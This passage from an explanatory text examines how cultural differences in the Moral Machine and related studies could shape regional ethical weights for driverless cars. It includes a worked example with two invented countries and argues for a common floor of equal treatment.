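| The fit over the large | 0.05 to 0.25 | Strongest in the Southern |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | Strongest in the Southern |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | Similar in all three |

Most of these differences are in how strongly people hold a shared preference. People in Eastern countries still favoured the young, but less than people elsewhere did. Awad and colleagues report that people in every country preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally.

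Even the gap between the extremes is modest. People spared the lawful group in 62.5% of decisions in the country with the weakest preference and 72.5% in the one with the strongest. At those rates, two random visitors from the first country would make the same choice about 53% of the time, compared with about 56% for one visitor from each country. A person's country is therefore a poor predictor of their view of jaywalking.

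Small samples add further uncertainty. If 101 visitors each completed one session, they made about 200 decisions about age. An AMCE from so few decisions has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 in either direction, which is wider than the whole range across countries. Large countries do not have this problem, but a regulator in a small country could not safely take weights from the data.

### What the differences correlate with

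Awad and colleagues compared the preferences with other facts about each country. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the countries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Feature of the country | Preference | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
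| Income per person | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from American answers on all nine preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

The researchers suggest that collectivist cultures favour the young less because they emphasise respect for older people. They also think that people in countries with weak institutions tolerate jaywalking because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. Both explanations are plausible, but the correlations cannot establish them. One weakness is that the individualism index comes largely from surveys of IBM employees.

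The correlations are also too weak to predict one country's preferences from its institutions. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in countries' ranks. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the rule of law goes with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in sparing the lawful.

The researchers also take the correlations as evidence that the data is reliable, despite the self-selected sample. They are right that careless answers would not correlate with outside measures of culture. But if young, educated men are over-represented in every country, the order of countries could be accurate even though the measured strength of each preference is wrong, and a designer needs accurate strengths to set weights.

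### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also had a "Classic" mode without cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people who judged three cases, with at least 200 people from each country. In every case, one death would save five workers from a runaway trolley:

| Case | What causes the one death | Average approval across countries |
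|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley moves to a side track and hits a worker there | 81% |
| Loop | The trolley moves to a side track, where a worker's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes a large man into the trolley's path | 51% |

Approval followed the same order in all 42 countries, but its level varied. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice one person. The researchers warn that this comparison exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones.

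Approval of sacrifice was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily find new friends and partners. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case. The researchers suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is more damaging where relationships are hard to replace. Only 23 countries had data on relational mobility, and the pattern came mostly from the few Asian countries among them.

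If this explanation is right, national averages partly measure what people feel able to say. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) provides some support. English and Chinese participants were asked how likely they were to act in such dilemmas, and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups rated other people's acceptance higher than their own willingness to act, but the gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less willing to flip the switch. Jiang and Harvey conclude that concern about other people's opinions influenced the Chinese participants more. If designers copied such answers, a car's decisions might partly reflect people's fear of disapproval.

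### Recent studies of driverless cars

In *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) tested cultural differences in trust in driverless cars. They recruited 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China, one country for each Moral Machine cluster. They varied whether the car protected its occupants or minimised harm, how much of the driving it did, and how severe the accident appeared, and then measured trust. Balanced samples improve on volunteers from a viral website, but a single country cannot represent a cluster whose members differ.

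*Regional differences in public perceptions of autonomous vehicles facing moral dilemmas* (2024) compares the United States with Hong Kong and mainland China, and suggests that collectivism may explain the differences. The Moral Machine puts Hong Kong and mainland China in the same cluster, so this kind of comparison can show differences within a cluster.

How much people from different cultures disagree may also depend on the question they are asked. Krügel and Uhl surveyed people in eight countries and found broad agreement on how to share risk in ordinary traffic, where nobody had to choose which kind of person would certainly die. A planner that shares risk and ignores personal features may therefore need less regional adjustment than the Moral Machine results suggest.

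### Adapting to local driving

The least controversial adaptations concern driving style, such as how drivers yield or how much space they leave. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that current driverless cars cannot adjust to different countries' driving norms.

*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a way to adapt driverless cars to different driving cultures. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights in a cost function from the way people drive. The method learns a general pattern of driving in one culture, then adjusts the weights using a small amount of data from a second culture.

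A car that learns from local drivers also learns their bad habits. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts wanted cars to recognise local customs, such as who usually yields, but not to copy unsafe ones. One safeguard is to rank rules by priority, as in the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues. A car can then learn from local data how much clearance to leave, but even deliberately corrupted data cannot override the safety rules, which stay at the top.

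That protection depends on what counts as a safety rule. If the rulebook treats the distance a car leaves when passing a cyclist as driving style, a car in a city where drivers squeeze past cyclists will learn to do the same.

### Regional versions of each design

A manufacturer could avoid regional differences by using one rule worldwide. In every country, a harm-minimising car in the shared example would swerve towards the cyclist, and a car following maximin would brake in its lane. Awad and colleagues argue that universal regulations face "an uphill battle", because people follow rules only when they consider them legitimate. This argument is weaker for cars than for human drivers, since software follows an unpopular rule as reliably as a popular one. But buyers may refuse the car, and voters may demand a ban after a crash.

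Rulebooks allow a compromise. Censi and colleagues suggest an international rulebook for rules that hold everywhere, with regional ones for matters such as which side of the road to use. The international rulebook can leave two rules unranked so that each region can rank them itself. Suppose it ranks protecting the cyclist first but leaves open whether protecting the pedestrians ranks above staying in lane. The car then takes path C in a region that ranks protecting the pedestrians higher, and path A in one that ranks staying in lane higher.

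Human safety ranks highest in every region, but regions disagree about whose safety comes first in a dilemma. If the top rule minimised everyone's total risk, the car would take path B in every region and the local rules would never matter. Local rules can affect the car's choice in a dilemma only if the international rulebook divides human safety into separate rules, such as one for pedestrians and one for passengers.

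Each country could also write its own valence table, which ranks people's claims to protection. The order of the cyclist and the pedestrians in the table would then determine which of them a car with the altruistic profile endangers. But ranks show only the direction of preferences, on which countries mostly agree, so national tables would look alike except where two preferences compete, as when a child crosses illegally and an elderly person crosses legally. Weights can also express differences in the strength of preferences.

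### How a small difference changes the path

Regional preference vectors would give each country its own weights. In the shared example, suppose every country gives lawful road users a weight of 1.0 and the passenger 0.8, and they differ only in w, the weight of a pedestrian who crosses illegally. The weighted harms are:

- path A: 2 × 0.30 × w + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.6w + 0.008
- path B: 0.45 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.466
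- path C: 2 × 0.05 × w + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.1w + 0.32

Path A has a lower score than path C when 0.5w is less than 0.312, so the choice changes at a weight of about 0.62. The car brakes in its lane below that weight and hits the barrier above it. Path B is chosen only if w exceeds 1.46.

The table applies this to two invented countries, Xenia and Yarrow, and to two ways of combining them:

| Whose weights | w | Path A | Path C | Choice |
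|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 0.70 | 0.428 | 0.390 | C: barrier |
| Yarrow | 0.58 | 0.356 | 0.378 | A: brake in lane |
| Average, each country counting equally | 0.64 | 0.392 | 0.384 | C: barrier |
| Average by population, Yarrow being three times as large | 0.61 | 0.374 | 0.381 | A: brake in lane |

Xenia and Yarrow both give jaywalkers less weight than lawful road users, and their weights differ by only 0.12. But in Xenia each pedestrian has a 5% risk of death and the passenger has a 40% risk, while in Yarrow those risks are 30% and 1%. A moderate difference between countries can therefore change who is hit.

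Even with a single worldwide vector, someone still has to decide how much each country counts. Awad and colleagues mention that their own averages could weight countries by number of visitors, by population, or equally. They consider each option justifiable but open to criticism.

The Moral Machine data cannot show whether real countries fall on both sides of the threshold. Under the voting system's probit model, sparing the lawful group in 62.5% of decisions corresponds to a score difference of 0.32, and sparing it in 72.5% corresponds to 0.60. In a choice between one lawful and one unlawful pedestrian, if the lawful pedestrian's death counted 1 on the model's scale, the relative weight w would be 0.68 in the first country and 0.40 in the second, so their cars would choose differently. If that death counted 2, w would be 0.84 and 0.70, and both cars would hit the barrier.

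Designers can also misread published scores as weights. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's country results as local benchmarks for robots that cannot help everyone at once. It rescales each preference across 117 countries, so that the country where the preference is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. The paper warns that a score in the middle does not mean indifference. Even in a country that scores 0 for sparing more lives, respondents spared the larger group in roughly 70% of decisions. A car that used the score as a weight would ignore the number of lives in that country.

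### Borders, visitors and minorities

A car that drives from Germany into France moves from the Western cluster to the Southern one. Drivers already have to follow each country's speed limits, but they can read those limits, and the people affected by a weight inside a planner cannot see it. When a passenger rides from Yarrow into Xenia, their risk of death in the same crash rises from 1% to 40%, and they probably don't know that anything has changed.

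A tourist from a city where everyone ignores pedestrian signals may step into the road in a country whose rules for driverless cars give jaywalkers little weight. Visitors have to obey local law, so a fine is fair. Losing protection from oncoming cars is a far harsher penalty, and a country that imposes it should at least publish the weight it uses.

National averages also hide disagreement within a country. Averaging can leave a minority with less than its proportional share of decisions, even when each country is averaged separately. Separate averages help people whose view is rare worldwide but common in their country. They don't help people who reject their own country's majority view, and who may have no practical way to avoid the cars.

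### Preferences that reflect inequality

Some regional differences are a reason not to adapt cars to local preferences. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred sparing executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral views. They also note that wealthier people, who are more likely to buy driverless cars early, are probably over-represented among the website's visitors, especially in unequal countries. Cars that followed these preferences could protect their wealthy owners over other people.

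A car that used local weights would also give women the least extra protection in the places where society already values their lives least. Visitors in nearly every country favoured women, but less so where women had worse health and survival compared with men. The measure of health and survival includes the number of girls "missing" at birth because of sex-selective abortion or infanticide.

Preferences about jaywalking may also reflect unequal conditions. In a poor district without safe crossings, people may cross illegally because they have no reasonable alternative. National weights set mainly by people from better-served districts would penalise these pedestrians for their district's lack of safe crossings.

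### Local rules above a common floor

The case for local adaptation rests on consent and local knowledge. People who share a road have a better claim to set its rules than a foreign manufacturer does, and they know what a flashing headlight or a hesitant step into the road usually means there. A single rule for every country might also just reflect the preferences of the countries where most of the engineers work.

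These are good reasons to let countries decide how cars yield, overtake and distribute small risks, but weaker reasons to let a majority decide that some people's lives count for less. A homeless person has the same interest in surviving in any country, and local support for ranking that person lower does not make the ranking fair to them.

A common minimum standard of equal treatment would forbid distinctions by gender, status, fitness and other personal features everywhere, as the German code already does in Germany, and leave other choices to each country. Bigman and Gray found that most people choose equal treatment when they can, but their evidence comes only from the United States and Britain. Responses from visitors around the world who used the Moral Machine's sliders also suggest a preference for equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness or status.

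Crossing illegally is conduct, not a personal feature, so this floor would not settle the shared example. Regulators could add a minimum weight for people who break traffic rules. With the other weights unchanged, a minimum of 0.65 would send the car into the barrier in both Xenia and Yarrow. Other crashes would have different thresholds, so cars in the two countries would still sometimes choose differently.

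Age would be the hardest part of the floor to agree on, especially in the Southern cluster, where people favoured the young most strongly.
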